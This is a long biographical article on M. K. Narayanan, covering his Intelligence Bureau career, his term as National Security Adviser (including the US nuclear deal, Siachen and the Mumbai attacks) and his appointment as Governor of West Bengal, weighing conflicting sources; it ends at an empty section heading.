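# M. K. Narayanan: Intelligence Bureau chief, National Security Adviser, Governor of West Bengal and columnist

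## Police officer and head of the Intelligence Bureau, 1955 to 1992

Mayankote Kelath Narayanan (born 10 March 1934) is a retired Indian police and intelligence officer who twice headed the Intelligence Bureau (IB), India's domestic intelligence agency. He later served Prime Minister Manmohan Singh as National Security Adviser (NSA), the prime minister's chief security official, and then became Governor of West Bengal. Since leaving office in 2014, he has written and spoken on security. He comes from Ottapalam, in what is now Kerala, and earned his degree at Loyola College in Madras.

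| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 1955 | Entry into the Indian Police Service; short district posting in Madras State |
| February 1959 | Move to the Intelligence Bureau |
| April 1987 to December 1989 or 1990 | Director of the Intelligence Bureau, first term |
| 1990 | Head of the Joint Intelligence Committee |
| January 1991 to early 1992 | Director of the Intelligence Bureau, second term |
| May 2004 | Special Adviser to the prime minister |
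| January 2005 to January 2010 | National Security Adviser |
| January 2010 to mid-2014 | Governor of West Bengal |
| From 2014 | Columnist and speaker |

The IB publishes almost nothing about its operations, so the evidence for Narayanan's years there comes from colleagues' memoirs, press profiles, parliamentary debates and two judicial inquiries. Most of these accounts are partisan.

### The agencies and their division of work

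The Indian Police Service (IPS) is the national corps that supplies India's senior police officers. Recruits join a state force, and the central government can then borrow them for its own agencies, an arrangement known as deputation. The Intelligence Bureau (IB) handles internal security and counter-intelligence, which means catching foreign spies. It fills most of its senior posts by deputation, and every director has been an IPS officer.

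The IB also collected intelligence abroad until September 1968, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi created a separate foreign agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, by executive order. *Profiles in intelligence* (Dheeraj Paramesha Chaya, 2024), an interview with the former Wing officer Vappala Balachandran, names R. N. Kao as the agency's founding chief. Several of the agency's first officers had spent decades on foreign work in the IB.

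Some in the IB never accepted the split. B. Raman, who served in the Research and Analysis Wing until the 1990s, recalled in the Indian Defence Review that the IB complained that the new agency gave it too little information about Khalistani militants, Sikh separatists seeking an independent state in Punjab. Since the militants had supporters in Britain and North America, the IB argued that it needed its own people there and obtained posts in London and Washington.

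The Joint Intelligence Committee was supposed to bring the agencies' work together. Balachandran told Chaya that each agency collected, collated and analysed its own material, then sent reports to the prime minister's office and the ministries concerned. The committee's job was to weigh those reports against one another, find the gaps and ask the agencies for more material.

Rajiv Gandhi, prime minister from 1984 to 1989, met the heads of the IB and the Research and Analysis Wing every morning at about nine and set them tasks. In late 1986 he also ordered each of them to send him a one-page summary by 9:30 every night, and he telephoned the chief if it was late. Narayanan inherited this routine when he took over the IB a few months later. It gave the director daily access to the prime minister, often before any committee had compared his information with anyone else's.

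### From Madras State to the director's office

Narayanan joined the Indian Police Service in 1955. According to *M. K. Narayanan*, an institutional biography from IIM Calcutta, he served briefly as a sub-divisional police officer, in charge of the police in part of a district, before moving to the Intelligence Bureau on deputation in February 1959. A 2010 Deccan Herald column dates the move to 1961. The earlier date is probably right, since the biography gives the month and his previous posting.

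The best portrait of his early IB years is *Why A New NSA Now?*, Raman's Outlook essay from when Narayanan left the post of NSA in 2010. The two men had overlapped at college but first met in July 1967, when Narayanan was an assistant director in a division dealing with communism and already known as a brilliant analyst. Young officers gathered for a noisy shared lunch in his room in South Block, a government building in New Delhi. Kao, then a joint director of the IB, had a room two doors away and would look in on them.

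In the best-known press profile of Narayanan, *Newsmaker* (Business Standard, January 2005), Aditi Phadnis wrote that he trained under Kao, whom she called India's best-known IB chief. Kao never headed the IB, but he was a senior officer there until he left to run the Research and Analysis Wing, so Narayanan could well have learned from him.

Raman lists Narayanan's later fields as communism at home and abroad, the Dravidian politics of Tamil Nadu, counter-intelligence, counter-insurgency and counter-terrorism. He singles out his work on the tribal insurgency in the north-eastern state of Tripura, and calls his contribution to counter-terrorism in Punjab and in Jammu and Kashmir very significant. He also credits Narayanan with training A. S. Dulat, who worked on Kashmir, and Ajit Doval, who later became director of the IB and then NSA. Raman was a friend of Narayanan and describes no operations,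 so his essay is better evidence of Narayanan's standing among his colleagues than of his results.

### Two terms, and how many prime ministers?

Narayanan became director in April 1987. Sources differ on when his first term ended. Lists of the bureau's directors show R. P. Joshi replacing him in December 1989, while the World Policy Conference's biography, *Mayankote Narayanan* (2024), gives 1987 to 1990 and lists him as head of the Joint Intelligence Committee "during 1990". A handover around the turn of the year would roughly fit both. domain-b's *M K Narayanan to handle NSA duties* (2005) dates the first term to 1989–90, which cannot be right because he was already director in November 1988. He returned in January 1991 and retired early in 1992.

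These dates mean that Narayanan was director under at most four prime ministers. Phadnis wrote that he had served under five, and the Business Standard repeated the figure in 2010. Rajiv Gandhi was already prime minister when Narayanan took over, and P. V. Narasimha Rao was prime minister when Narayanan retired. Only V. P. Singh and Chandra Shekhar held the office between them, and Narayanan served under Singh only for the weeks, or at most months, before Singh appointed his own director.

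The IB's leadership changed soon after the government did. Rajiv Gandhi's Congress party lost the election of November 1989, and the new prime minister, V. P. Singh, appointed Joshi to head the IB. Narayanan became chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, a post to which the government had earlier moved an outgoing head of the Research and Analysis Wing, according to Raman in the Indian Defence Review. V. P. Singh's government fell in November 1990. Chandra Shekhar then formed a minority government that depended on Congress votes, and Narayanan was again head of the IB by January 1991.

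Phadnis reported that Rajiv Gandhi had insisted on Narayanan's return and wanted Joshi, a relative of V. P. Singh's cabinet secretary Vinod Pande, removed. S. Jaipal Reddy, an opposition member of the upper house, said much the same in the Rajya Sabha's *Short Duration Discussion* (1993) on Gandhi's assassination. He claimed to have "enough evidence" that Congress had secured the appointment, and called Narayanan both one of India's outstanding intelligence officers and passionately loyal to Gandhi. Reddy had a motive for saying this, because Congress members were blaming V. P. Singh's government for Gandhi's death and it suited him to point out that Congress's own choice was running the IB when it happened. Still, two accounts from different sources agree, and the balance of seats in parliament makes the story plausible.

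Raman disputed that Narayanan owed his posts to patronage. He wrote in Outlook that Narayanan got on as well with V. P. Singh and Chandra Shekhar as with Rajiv Gandhi, and that he cultivated politicians because it helped him do the job. Patronage may also have played a part, because a director who met the prime minister daily would become close to him, and the next prime minister had reason to want somebody else.

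Early in Narayanan's second term, in March 1991, Congress accused the government of having Haryana policemen watch Rajiv Gandhi's house. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1991) that the central government had not known about it and that Haryana's police chief denied giving the order. According to Phadnis, the IB advised that the practice was unacceptable. According to The 1991 Project, a history of that year's economic reforms, Chandra Shekhar resigned on 6 March and stayed on as caretaker prime minister through the election campaign, during which Gandhi died.

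### The note for Gorbachev

In November 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose own multinational state was under strain, visited Delhi and asked how India held itself together. Rajiv Gandhi passed the question to Narayanan, then director of the IB. In ThePrint's *Gorbachev once asked Rajiv what keeps India together*, Narayanan recalls listing the major insurgencies and law-and-order crises since 1947 and appending a note on what the government had done in each case. The list began with the communist risings of the late 1940s in Telangana and North Bengal and went on to the Naga insurgency in the north-east, the agitations over language, the Maoist Naxalites, communal riots and Sikh militancy.

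Mani Shankar Aiyar, then a joint secretary in the prime minister's office, thought Narayanan's paper missed the point. In his memoirs he called it a "thorough policeman's job" that offered no dimension beyond "thumbscrews on the nails of rebels". He wrote that Gandhi, after reading it, asked him whether this was really how they had held the country together. On Gandhi's instructions, Aiyar wrote a new paper and attached Narayanan's as an annex. When Gandhi went to Moscow in July 1989, Gorbachev had not even glanced at it.

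Aiyar tells stories for effect, and ThePrint found that an internal Soviet report of the visit does not mention the request. But Narayanan's own summary matches Aiyar's on the main point, that he had catalogued disturbances and the state's response to them. Someone else would have had to explain federalism, elections and the redrawing of state boundaries along linguistic lines. It seems a little unfair to blame Narayanan for answering as an internal security chief, since Gandhi chose to ask him.

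### Sri Lanka and Punjab

Phadnis's profile includes two opposite verdicts on Narayanan's record. "Some people say his career is a string of failures," she wrote, without naming them. She gave as examples the sending of Indian troops to Sri Lanka, the handling of Punjab and the assassination of Rajiv Gandhi.

On Sri Lanka, she blamed a "massive botch-up in domestic intelligence" on Narayanan's watch. India sent its Peace-Keeping Force to the island under a July 1987 accord meant to end the war between the Sri Lankan government and Tamil separatists. The force was soon fighting the strongest separatist group, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE). Narayanan had been director for less than four months when the troops landed, and the Research and Analysis Wing was responsible for foreign intelligence.

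However, Raman's account of Sri Lanka policy in the Indian Defence Review is scathing about everyone involved, including the IB. Indira Gandhi had relied on a single lead agency. Under her son, Raman writes, the Research and Analysis Wing, the IB, military intelligence, the army, the foreign ministry and the Tamil Nadu police all dealt with the Tamil groups. The groups took money from each without the others knowing. The agencies' chiefs encouraged the prime minister when they should have urged caution, and the Joint Intelligence Committee failed to impose order. Raman had heard that the army chief, General Sundarji, promised to finish the job within a month and blamed the intelligence agencies when he could not.

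Raman belonged to a rival agency, but he blames Rajiv Gandhi for most of the confusion and criticises the others involved too. By his account, Phadnis's charge names the wrong kind of intelligence and blames one official for the prime minister's decision. Narayanan is still open to a narrower criticism, because the IB was one of several agencies working at cross purposes, and he ran it from April 1987 and is described by domain-b as a specialist in Sri Lankan affairs. Raman does not date the payments, so it is unclear how many were made while Narayanan was in charge. Narayanan was not responsible for the committee's failure in 1987, since he became its chairman only in 1990.

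The Punjab charge is the weakest of the three. Phadnis complains that India responded to the insurgency with military force when it needed intelligence work. But the most notorious military action, the army's assault on militants in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, took place in June 1984, almost three years before Narayanan became director. In any case, governments decide when to use troops. A fair assessment would depend on what the IB contributed in Punjab between 1987 and 1992, and the public evidence on that is poor on both sides. Phadnis cites no specific failure, and Raman gives no example to support his praise.

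### The assassination of Rajiv Gandhi

On 21 May 1991 an LTTE suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi at an election meeting at Sriperumbudur in Tamil Nadu. Narayanan was director of the IB at the time, and protecting threatened leaders was part of its work, so this charge cannot be dismissed on the grounds that he was not in office or that the matter was outside the IB's remit.

The government appointed Justice J. S. Verma six days later to find out whether better security could have prevented the killing. He reported in June 1992. A second inquiry under Justice M. C. Jain examined the wider chain of events, and its interim report reproduces Verma's main findings. According to these findings, the IB had to assess the threat to Gandhi, collect what every agency knew, pass this to the states he visited and coordinate with their police chiefs. It also had to give the government its candid professional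 opinion on the protection he needed, including any deficiencies in what he was getting.

Verma held that the IB had failed in one of these duties by not giving the Tamil Nadu government its information about the threat. In his view, the central government bore more responsibility for Gandhi's safety in Tamil Nadu because the state had been under direct rule from Delhi since January 1991.

The findings on Gandhi's guard favour the IB. As prime minister he had the Special Protection Group, an elite force set up after his mother's assassination in 1984, but the 1988 law covered only the serving prime minister and his family. V. P. Singh's government withdrew this protection on 30 January 1990, when, by the usual dating, Joshi headed the IB. Verma called the withdrawal unjustified. He also found that the government had provided no suitable substitute, although the IB had proposed using either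 former members of the group or an escort from the National Security Guard, the commando force. Frontline's *A political agenda* reports that Jain, too, pointed to an IB warning about National Security Guard cover in Chandra Shekhar's time. According to a speaker in the Rajya Sabha (1998), Verma concluded that adequate alternative cover could have averted Gandhi's assassination.

In 1993, Reddy read out in the Rajya Sabha a passage by Verma that hurt Narayanan personally. Verma had the impression that Narayanan was dissatisfied with the arrangements and feared for Gandhi's safety, but that "for some undisclosed reason, he was ineffective", and that he had kept silent about it even to the commission. If the impression was correct, Verma added, such a disability in the holder of a high office was disturbing. His criticism, which was conditional, was that Narayanan saw the danger but did not,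 or could not, get anyone to act. Reddy thought this too harsh.

Verma went further in an interview with the magazine India Today in August 1993. Arjun Singh, a former minister who had fallen out with the Congress leadership, read from it in the Lok Sabha's *Discussion under Rule 193* (1995). Verma had said that his finding of withheld information rested on two affidavits, one from an official of the Research and Analysis Wing and one from a joint director of the IB. He considered the details too sensitive to publish. Asked how Narayanan had answered the charge, he said the replies were "evasive or otherwise unsatisfactory". Jaswant Singh, an opposition member, objected that the House should hold ministers to account rather than discuss a retired civil servant's silence.

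Narayanan's defenders at first included the government. In December 1992 Narasimha Rao's ministry told parliament that it found it "difficult to share the perception" of the commission about lapses by the IB, and that Gandhi's alternative cover had been comprehensive and adequate. Verma replied that ministers had given no reasons. Outlook's *Commissions, Omissions* records that the government first rejected his findings and then accepted them under pressure. By mid-1995 it was moving against several retired officials, including Pande. Reddy protested in the Rajya Sabha's *Re. Proceedings Against Former Cabinet Secretary for Wrong Advice on Security Cover* (1995), and said he was speaking for Narayanan as well as Pande. He argued that the law required a commission to give formal notice to anyone it meant to criticise, and that Verma's remarks about these officers were invalid without it. This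 is a serious procedural objection, but it does not address what the IB knew.

*The Assassination of Rajiv Gandhi* (Raman, 2018), an excerpt from Raman's memoir, is the fullest criticism by an intelligence insider. A few months before the killing, German intelligence reported that a Sri Lankan Tamil living in Germany, reputedly an explosives expert, had been visiting Madras. The IB looked into it and maintained that he was not one, but Raman thinks it never checked properly. He adds that the IB was better at intercepting LTTE communications and the Research and Analysis Wing better at breaking codes, and that neither told the other. He blames the IB and the Tamil Nadu police for the lack of effective explosives checks and access control at the meeting. After the Verma report, the IB held a session where officers were supposed to examine their own shortcomings. Raman asked them to review how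 they had handled the German tip, but they refused, and nobody admitted to any failings.

Raman had himself warned of a Tamil threat to Gandhi, so he has a stake in the story. He acknowledges that his warnings were assessments with no source report behind them. In a companion piece in the Indian Defence Review, he writes that people throughout the capital were convinced that Sri Lankan Tamils would never harm a family that had done so much for them. He includes the Joint Intelligence Committee, which Narayanan led for part of that period. In the same piece, he divides the blame among two governments, the intelligence agencies and the state police. Verma also blamed the Congress organisers at Sriperumbudur, whose single barricades, poor lighting and uncontrolled crowd made access control ineffective.

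A graver allegation has much less evidence behind it. K. Ragothaman, who led the investigation for the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal detective agency, claimed in a book that Narayanan had withheld a video of the meeting, and that the CBI had opened a preliminary enquiry naming him as a suspect before its chief buried the case. DNA's *IB hid crucial video on Rajiv Gandhi murder* (2012) reported the claim without a reply from Narayanan. Ragothaman relied on a letter that Narayanan sent Chandra Shekhar the day after the killing, in which he wrote that officials were scanning video pictures to identify a woman. The letter is evidence that the IB had footage, but poor evidence of concealment, since Narayanan was telling the prime minister about it.

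This is the only one of Phadnis's three charges that holds up, at least in part. The IB under Narayanan did not give Tamil Nadu the information it should have had, and a Supreme Court judge found his explanations inadequate. But politicians made the decision that left Gandhi without his trained guard, and they made it when someone else was director.

### The favourable verdict and retirement

Phadnis also reported the verdict of people who had worked with Narayanan. They remembered his "superb networking with the political establishment", how he persuaded ministers and officials that they needed large and powerful intelligence-gathering structures to get intelligence they could act on, and how much power the intelligence community had in his time. A former CBI director who had served under him in the IB wrote in Outlook's *Aye Aye, MK* that no other police officer, including Kao, had ever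 enjoyed as much authority and credibility.

This testimony comes from friends and former subordinates, and it is about his influence, some of which he surely owed to Rajiv Gandhi. Raman, who did not admire Gandhi's Sri Lanka policy, thought no other prime minister had taken such an active interest in the two agencies, and the morning meetings and nightly summaries were in place before Narayanan arrived. Gandhi's assassination also makes the praise harder to take at face value. If Verma was right, Narayanan knew that Gandhi was badly protected but could not get the protection changed, even though he was the best-connected intelligence chief of his day and the prime minister depended on Gandhi's party to stay in office.

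Narayanan retired in early 1992 and handed over to V. G. Vaidya. According to a press report from the time, reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education, he was in line for the governorship of Karnataka, and unnamed insiders called him the most politically active intelligence chief since independence. He did not become a governor until 2010. The government awarded him the Padma Shri, a civilian honour, in 1992, the year Verma delivered his report. He remained outside government for about twelve years, until Congress returned to power in May 2004 and Manmohan Singh brought him into the prime minister's office.

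## National Security Adviser to Manmohan Singh, 2004 to 2010

As Manmohan Singh's Special Adviser, Narayanan dealt with security and intelligence and held the rank of a junior minister. When the NSA, former foreign secretary J. N. Dixit, died in early January 2005, Singh gave Narayanan the NSA's duties as well, though only "till further orders", as domain-b reported. According to Phadnis, the government was considering splitting the post into external and internal halves, but few retired officials were senior enough to take the external one. The post was never split, and Narayanan, who had no diplomatic experience, held both jobs for five years.

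### An intelligence officer in a diplomat's post

India created the post of NSA in 1998 on the American model. Subramaniam's 2010 assessment of the office, *National Security Advisor*, borrowed two American scholars' description of the US role, in which the adviser must give the president confidential advice and still be known as an honest broker among officials who disagree.

No statute defines the Indian NSA's powers. He reports to the prime minister, who decides how much authority he has. Formally, the Home Ministry was responsible for the IB, while the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, handled the administration of the Research and Analysis Wing. But according to a confidential embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010), Digvijay Singh, a Congress general secretary, told American diplomats in January 2010 that in practice both agencies and the CBI reported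 to the prime minister's office through Narayanan. In another cable, which The Hindu published, the American ambassador Timothy Roemer wrote that Narayanan "seldom lost a bureaucratic or policy battle". Roemer attributed this to Narayanan's intelligence background and his ties to the Gandhi family.

Both earlier holders of the post, Brajesh Mishra and Dixit, had been career diplomats. Raman's essay in Outlook lists what Narayanan did differently. He revived the Joint Intelligence Committee, which had been in limbo under three prime ministers, and made it the government's main analytical body again. He appointed more academics to the National Security Advisory Board, which retired officials had dominated, and set up task forces on relations with the United States, on China and on the working of the intelligence agencies. He also tried to plan what intelligence the agencies would need to be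 able to collect, particularly on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

Raman admitted that he had little direct access to reliable information about these years, and he listed initiatives but wrote almost nothing about what they achieved. He was also unexpectedly critical of his friend, writing that Narayanan had failed to raise morale in the Research and Analysis Wing or to make the intelligence agencies more cohesive. An intelligence veteran with authority over all the agencies should have been good at these tasks.

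### The nuclear agreement with the United States

India had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998 and had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 45 countries that set common rules for nuclear exports, therefore kept India out of the trade in reactors and fuel. In March 2005 the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, offered to discuss ending this isolation. David Mulford, then the American ambassador in Delhi, recalls in *Forging Trust with India* (Mulford, 2024) that the offer took the Indians completely by surprise. Under the bargain that followed, India would keep its weapons but open its civilian reactors to international inspection. The United States would change its law and persuade the other suppliers to make an exception for India.

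Singh and President George W. Bush announced the nuclear deal in a joint statement in Washington on 18 July 2005. The Indian delegation had reviewed the draft at its hotel the evening before. Anil Kakodkar, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to support it because he thought it exposed the weapons programme and India's long-term reactor research to outside constraints. Several senior figures criticised him sharply, but Singh said India could not go ahead if Kakodkar objected. The next day, Kakodkar used a paper napkin to write out wording he could accept. He recounts these events in *Nuke deal* (Kakodkar, 2020), an excerpt from his memoirs.

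Kakodkar recalls that Narayanan was at the meeting and that everyone but himself gave the draft strong or cautious support. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, then a director in the prime minister's office, recalls that Narayanan and the office's own staff backed Kakodkar, according to The Wire, which cited an essay Varma contributed to another scientist's memoirs. Narayanan may have been one of the cautious supporters. Neither man credits him with any of the wording. Shyam Saran, the foreign secretary, wrote in *Alternative facts on the nuclear deal* (Saran, 2018) that the changes were "tweaks" for Kakodkar's benefit, which Saran and the American under secretary of state Nicholas Burns then worked into the text.

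Next, India had to produce a plan to separate the civilian and military sides of its nuclear programme, which its scientists had built as one system, and decide which reactors to open to inspectors. Narayanan's part is clearest here. At Varma's suggestion, an "apex group" came together on 1 September 2005 to settle India's position before its diplomats met the Americans. Its members included Kakodkar, the government's principal scientific adviser, R. Chidambaram, and the country's most senior military officer. Saran says that Narayanan chaired it and that the Foreign Ministry had no seat, although Saran was the negotiator. Saran's instructions sometimes reached him on the eve of a meeting. In his book, quoted by DNA, he complained that he was often negotiating with both Burns and the prime minister's office.

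Varma thought the group was necessary because the Foreign Ministry was acting on its own and causing "complete chaos". According to The Wire, the ministry at first accepted an American proposal to treat any reactor connected to the electricity grid as civilian, which would have opened most of India's reactors to inspection. Saran denies that his ministry and the scientists were ever sharply divided. He says the ministry held to the group's decision to keep the fast breeder reactors, an experimental type central to India's long-term plans, off the civilian list. Each man is defending his own side's record, but they agree that the group made the important decisions.

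Kakodkar adds that it was Narayanan's idea for the two of them to stay away from the table. They waited in their hotel rooms while Saran and Burns negotiated, and discussed the new drafts that arrived every two or three hours. This gave them time to think and to correct course. When necessary, Narayanan met his American counterpart, Stephen Hadley.

The Americans wanted at least 18 reactors under inspection. R. Chidambaram replied that only India could decide what its weapons programme needed, and by early February 2006 Singh had taken his side. Fuel supply was harder to settle. American-supplied reactors at Tarapur had run into trouble over fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test, so India was unwilling to accept permanent inspections without a lifetime supply. Mulford says American law did not allow an unconditional guarantee. Talks broke down on the night before Bush and Singh met in Delhi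 on 2 March 2006. The next morning the scientists Kakodkar and R. Chidambaram, rather than Narayanan, came up with a formula on "corrective measures" that India could take if supplies failed, and Bush approved the final language that day.

The US Congress changed the law in December 2006 through the Hyde Act, which set conditions that many in India resented. R. Chidambaram called it a "hideous act". Some retired nuclear scientists had serious reservations about the whole agreement, and Narayanan arranged for them to put these to Singh in person. Raman credits Narayanan with not simply dismissing the scientists.

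Negotiating the bilateral text, known as the 123 Agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, took up much of 2007. Mulford names three key figures on the Indian side: Saran, by then the prime minister's envoy for the talks, Narayanan, and the new foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon. In May, Squassoni (2007) wrote in *Giving an Inch, Taking a Mile* that Menon had just been in Washington to save a troubled deal. In July Narayanan led a delegation there that included Menon and Kakodkar, and the two sides settled the text. The analyst Dhruva Jaishankar (2009) explains that it allowed reprocessing in a special facility under inspection and promised American help with a fuel reserve.

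In 2008 the communist parties withdrew their support from the government over the deal, but the government survived a confidence vote in July. India agreed inspection terms with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in September the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver, which required the consent of every member. Narayanan's World Policy Conference biography says he led the talks with the agency and with other governments, but gives no details. In a second cable published by Scoop, American diplomats recalled Menon taking a hard line at a critical moment in the suppliers' deliberations.

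The same biography calls Narayanan both the agreement's "principal negotiator and architect" and "a key negotiator". The second description is better. Kakodkar names Saran and Burns as the primary interlocutors, and the original proposal was American. Menon claims no central role for himself and names the colleagues who worked with him, according to Frontline's *A diplomat's musings*, a review of his memoirs. Narayanan ran the committee that decided how much India could concede, and he linked the suspicious scientists with the diplomats. Roemer's embassy valued him as someone who could "bang heads" in the Indian bureaucracy. This work was different from negotiating, but without someone doing it Singh might well have had no agreed brief to negotiate from.

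### China and the Siachen glacier

Narayanan was also Singh's Special Representative for the boundary talks with China. The two countries fought a war over their Himalayan frontier in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. In April 2005 they adopted guiding principles for a settlement, the first of three planned stages. The second, a framework for applying the principles, was still unfinished when he left office. Raman did not blame Narayanan for this, because he thought Singh himself was unsure how fast to move while Indians remained so distrustful of China. He expected no more progress under Narayanan's successor unless Singh made up his mind.

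Narayanan had firmer views on Pakistan. Indian and Pakistani soldiers have faced each other since 1984 around the Siachen glacier in Kashmir, at heights of up to 20,000 feet, where the climate has killed more of them than gunfire. By Saran's account, the two governments came close to an agreement in 2006. The Hindu's *India, Pakistan nearly agreed on Siachen three times* (2017) and DNA summarise the terms given in his book. Each army would confirm the other's existing positions on signed maps, and both would then withdraw on a fixed schedule under joint monitoring. The maps would have the same legal force as the agreement. Saran says he had cleared the draft with the army, the intelligence chiefs and the ministries concerned.

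The draft agreement on Siachen went to the Cabinet Committee on Security on the eve of talks with Pakistan in May 2006. Saran writes that Narayanan "launched into a bitter offensive" at the meeting. He argued that Pakistan could not be trusted, that the public and the opposition would object, and that withdrawal would weaken India's position against both Pakistan and China. The army chief, General J. J. Singh, who had gone along with earlier drafts, joined him. The home and defence ministers proposed further study, and the prime minister said nothing. When Narayanan suggested taking Siachen off the agenda with Pakistan altogether, the defence minister, Pranab Mukherjee, objected that Rajiv Gandhi had agreed to put it there.

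Narayanan responded to Saran in ThePrint's *It was Pranab Mukherjee who opposed demilitarisation of Siachen in 2006* (2017). He said Saran had been "less than fair" and had flattered him by supposing that one speech could change the minds of an army chief and a cabinet committee. He added that Saran had left out Mukherjee's "very impassioned plea" to defer the matter.

In both accounts Mukherjee favours delay, and Narayanan, at least in this reply, does not deny having argued against the agreement. The accounts differ over who persuaded the others at the meeting. General Singh later told an Indian newspaper, in remarks that Dawn repeated, that the army had opposed any withdrawal unless Pakistan first authenticated the troop positions. According to Saran, Pakistan had accepted that condition, so it does not explain why the general changed his mind. A US cable from late 2006, reproduced in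 Dawn's *2006*, records an Indian journalist's view that the prime minister still wanted a settlement after the May meeting and was waiting until it became politically feasible. Narayanan helped to stop the draft, but the prime minister had the authority to overrule him and chose not to.

### The Mumbai attacks

On the evening of 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, came ashore in Mumbai. They attacked hotels and other targets, and it took until 29 November to defeat them. According to The Wire's *Total Recall*, they killed 166 people and injured more than 300.

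The government had received many warnings. Balachandran, the former intelligence officer, who sat on Maharashtra's inquiry into the attacks, says in The Free Press Journal that signs of a commando-style assault on Mumbai, probably from the sea, had been accumulating since 2006. Narayanan warned in 2006 that attackers might strike nuclear plants from the sea. Oneindia's *Mumbai attack planners were familiar with NSG strategies* reports a book co-author's count of 26 American alerts between 2006 and August 2008. They mentioned Mumbai, Lashkar, a sea landing and all but one of the eventual targets. Much of this came from David Headley, a Pakistani-American who had scouted the city for the group. Raman (2009) refers to further reports from Indian and American intelligence in September 2008, and Dawn reports that intelligence sources claim to have sent another warning about Lashkar's "sea wing"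 eight days before the attack.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and the navy chief insisted that his service had received nothing "actionable", though he also admitted a "systemic failure". Balachandran's explanation in an interview with Nanjappa (2014) partly reconciles the two positions. He counted 16 alerts, but said that an agency that only passes on an alert, without telling field staff how it applies to their area, will get only the standard response. The IB's failure to warn Tamil Nadu in 1991 was more basic, but in both cases the local police lacked what they needed.

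Open's *All That Went Wrong on 26/11* reviews a memoir by K. M. Chandrasekhar, then cabinet secretary, that describes the confusion in Delhi. The NSA, the Cabinet Secretariat, the Home Ministry, the Finance Ministry and military intelligence shared responsibility for security, with "no real coordination mechanism". One standing crisis committee covered natural disasters and another covered hijackings. Chandrasekhar had no intelligence to go on and did not know until late that night what was happening in Mumbai. He mentions a Research and Analysis Wing report of a small vessel heading for the city, perhaps the nearest thing to a real-time warning, and says that nobody put the pieces together in time.

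Narayanan did not command the coastguard or the Mumbai police, and the Home Ministry was responsible for internal security. But connecting reports from different agencies was the NSA's job, he had revived a committee for that purpose, and he had been in the post for almost four years. Raman wrote in Outlook that the lack of any single command during the attack was "a measure of MK's failure" to build up counter-terrorism. This criticism carries some weight because Raman was a friend and his essay otherwise defends Narayanan.

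Shivraj Patil, the home minister, lost his job. Narayanan also offered to resign, but Singh asked him to stay. In January 2014, while Governor of West Bengal, Narayanan said publicly that the government had received intelligence before the attacks. His statement confirms that information existed but not who failed to act on it, and the central government never held an inquiry to find out. Chandrasekhar says a senior minister told him he would have to conduct one, but it never took place.

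Ram Pradhan, the former home secretary who chaired Maharashtra's inquiry, told DNA (2017) that no officer of a central agency appeared before it. He went to see P. Chidambaram, the new home minister, and found Narayanan with him. Pradhan asked whether the agencies had received a particular report in August 2006. One of the two men replied that they would neither confirm nor deny it, but Pradhan's account does not make clear which. Chidambaram argued that a committee appointed by a state had no power to question central officers.

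The reforms that followed mostly strengthened the Home Ministry. In December 2008 parliament created the National Investigation Agency, a federal police body for terrorism cases. Chidambaram also planned a National Counter-terrorism Centre under his ministry, to be running by the end of 2010, according to domain-b's *Ex-foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, is new NSA* (2010). State governments later objected to the centre, and it never opened. In speeches after visiting the centre's American model in November 2009, Chidambaram made plain that he wanted one organisation, reporting to him, to handle intelligence, internal security and counter-terrorism, most of which was Narayanan's responsibility.

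### Hackers, and a disputed departure

In his last weeks as NSA, Narayanan told The Times of London that hackers had targeted his office and other government departments on 15 December 2009. According to NDTV, the attack came as an email with a PDF attachment containing a Trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer and copy or delete its files. Officials had to stay logged off until technicians had removed it. Narayanan said China was the main suspect and the suspicion seemed well founded, but he conceded that the exact source was hard to trace. China denied involvement. American companies reported attacks from China on the same date.

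The prime minister's office was less forthcoming. One of its officials said there had been attempts but "no breach", according to Hindustan Times' *No breach in computer security system* (2010). Perhaps the Trojan took no data, but if staff had to stay off their computers while technicians removed it, the email had infected those machines. When Parliament asked about the hacking in February, a minister replied that the government was still collecting information, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Hacking of Indian computers* (2010).

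Narayanan had left by then. On 15 January he confirmed to Roemer that he was leaving. Narayanan, who was 75, said that he had discussed a move with Singh as early as June 2009, that he found the pace of the job "brutal", and that after five years it was time to go. When Roemer asked whether he was leaving voluntarily, Narayanan dodged the question. The embassy found his explanation "somewhat unconvincing" because he had been busily cultivating senior Americans until the end of 2009.

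Digvijay Singh told the embassy that if Narayanan was leaving, it was because of his age and his turf battle with Chidambaram. Business Standard's *Not so PC!* had described the dispute in December and said Narayanan had been on the defensive since the Mumbai attacks. When Roemer raised the rivalry, Narayanan joked that the home minister sometimes needed somebody "to check him and put a bit in his mouth".

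Raman had another explanation. Singh had spent his first term building relations with the United States and Europe, and Narayanan had suited that policy better than diplomats with Cold War habits. For his second term Singh wanted a new approach to Pakistan, and Narayanan could not give up his suspicions. Siachen fits this explanation, as does Roemer's description of Narayanan's instincts on Kashmir and Pakistan as "obstructionist". Menon, who took over on 23 January, had served as high commissioner in Islamabad and favoured dialogue.

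Both explanations may be true, but there is more evidence for the quarrel with Chidambaram. Varadarajan (2010) reported in *Slimmer portfolio awaits new NSA* on 16 January, before the government had settled on a successor, that the post would concentrate on diplomacy and leave internal security to others. He dated this shift to Chidambaram's arrival at the Home Ministry. Narayanan told Roemer much the same about intelligence. If Pakistan had been the only difficulty, Singh could have replaced a hawk with a diplomat and left the NSA's powers as they were.

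## Governor of West Bengal, 2010 to 2014

Narayanan became Governor of West Bengal on 24 January 2010, the day after Menon took over as NSA. He said the appointment surprised him because he was a civil servant, according to Rediff's *M K Narayanan sworn in West Bengal Governor* (2010). But by his own account he and Singh had discussed a move months earlier, so it cannot have been a complete surprise. The Constitution describes the post at length but gives it very little power.

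### What a governor can do

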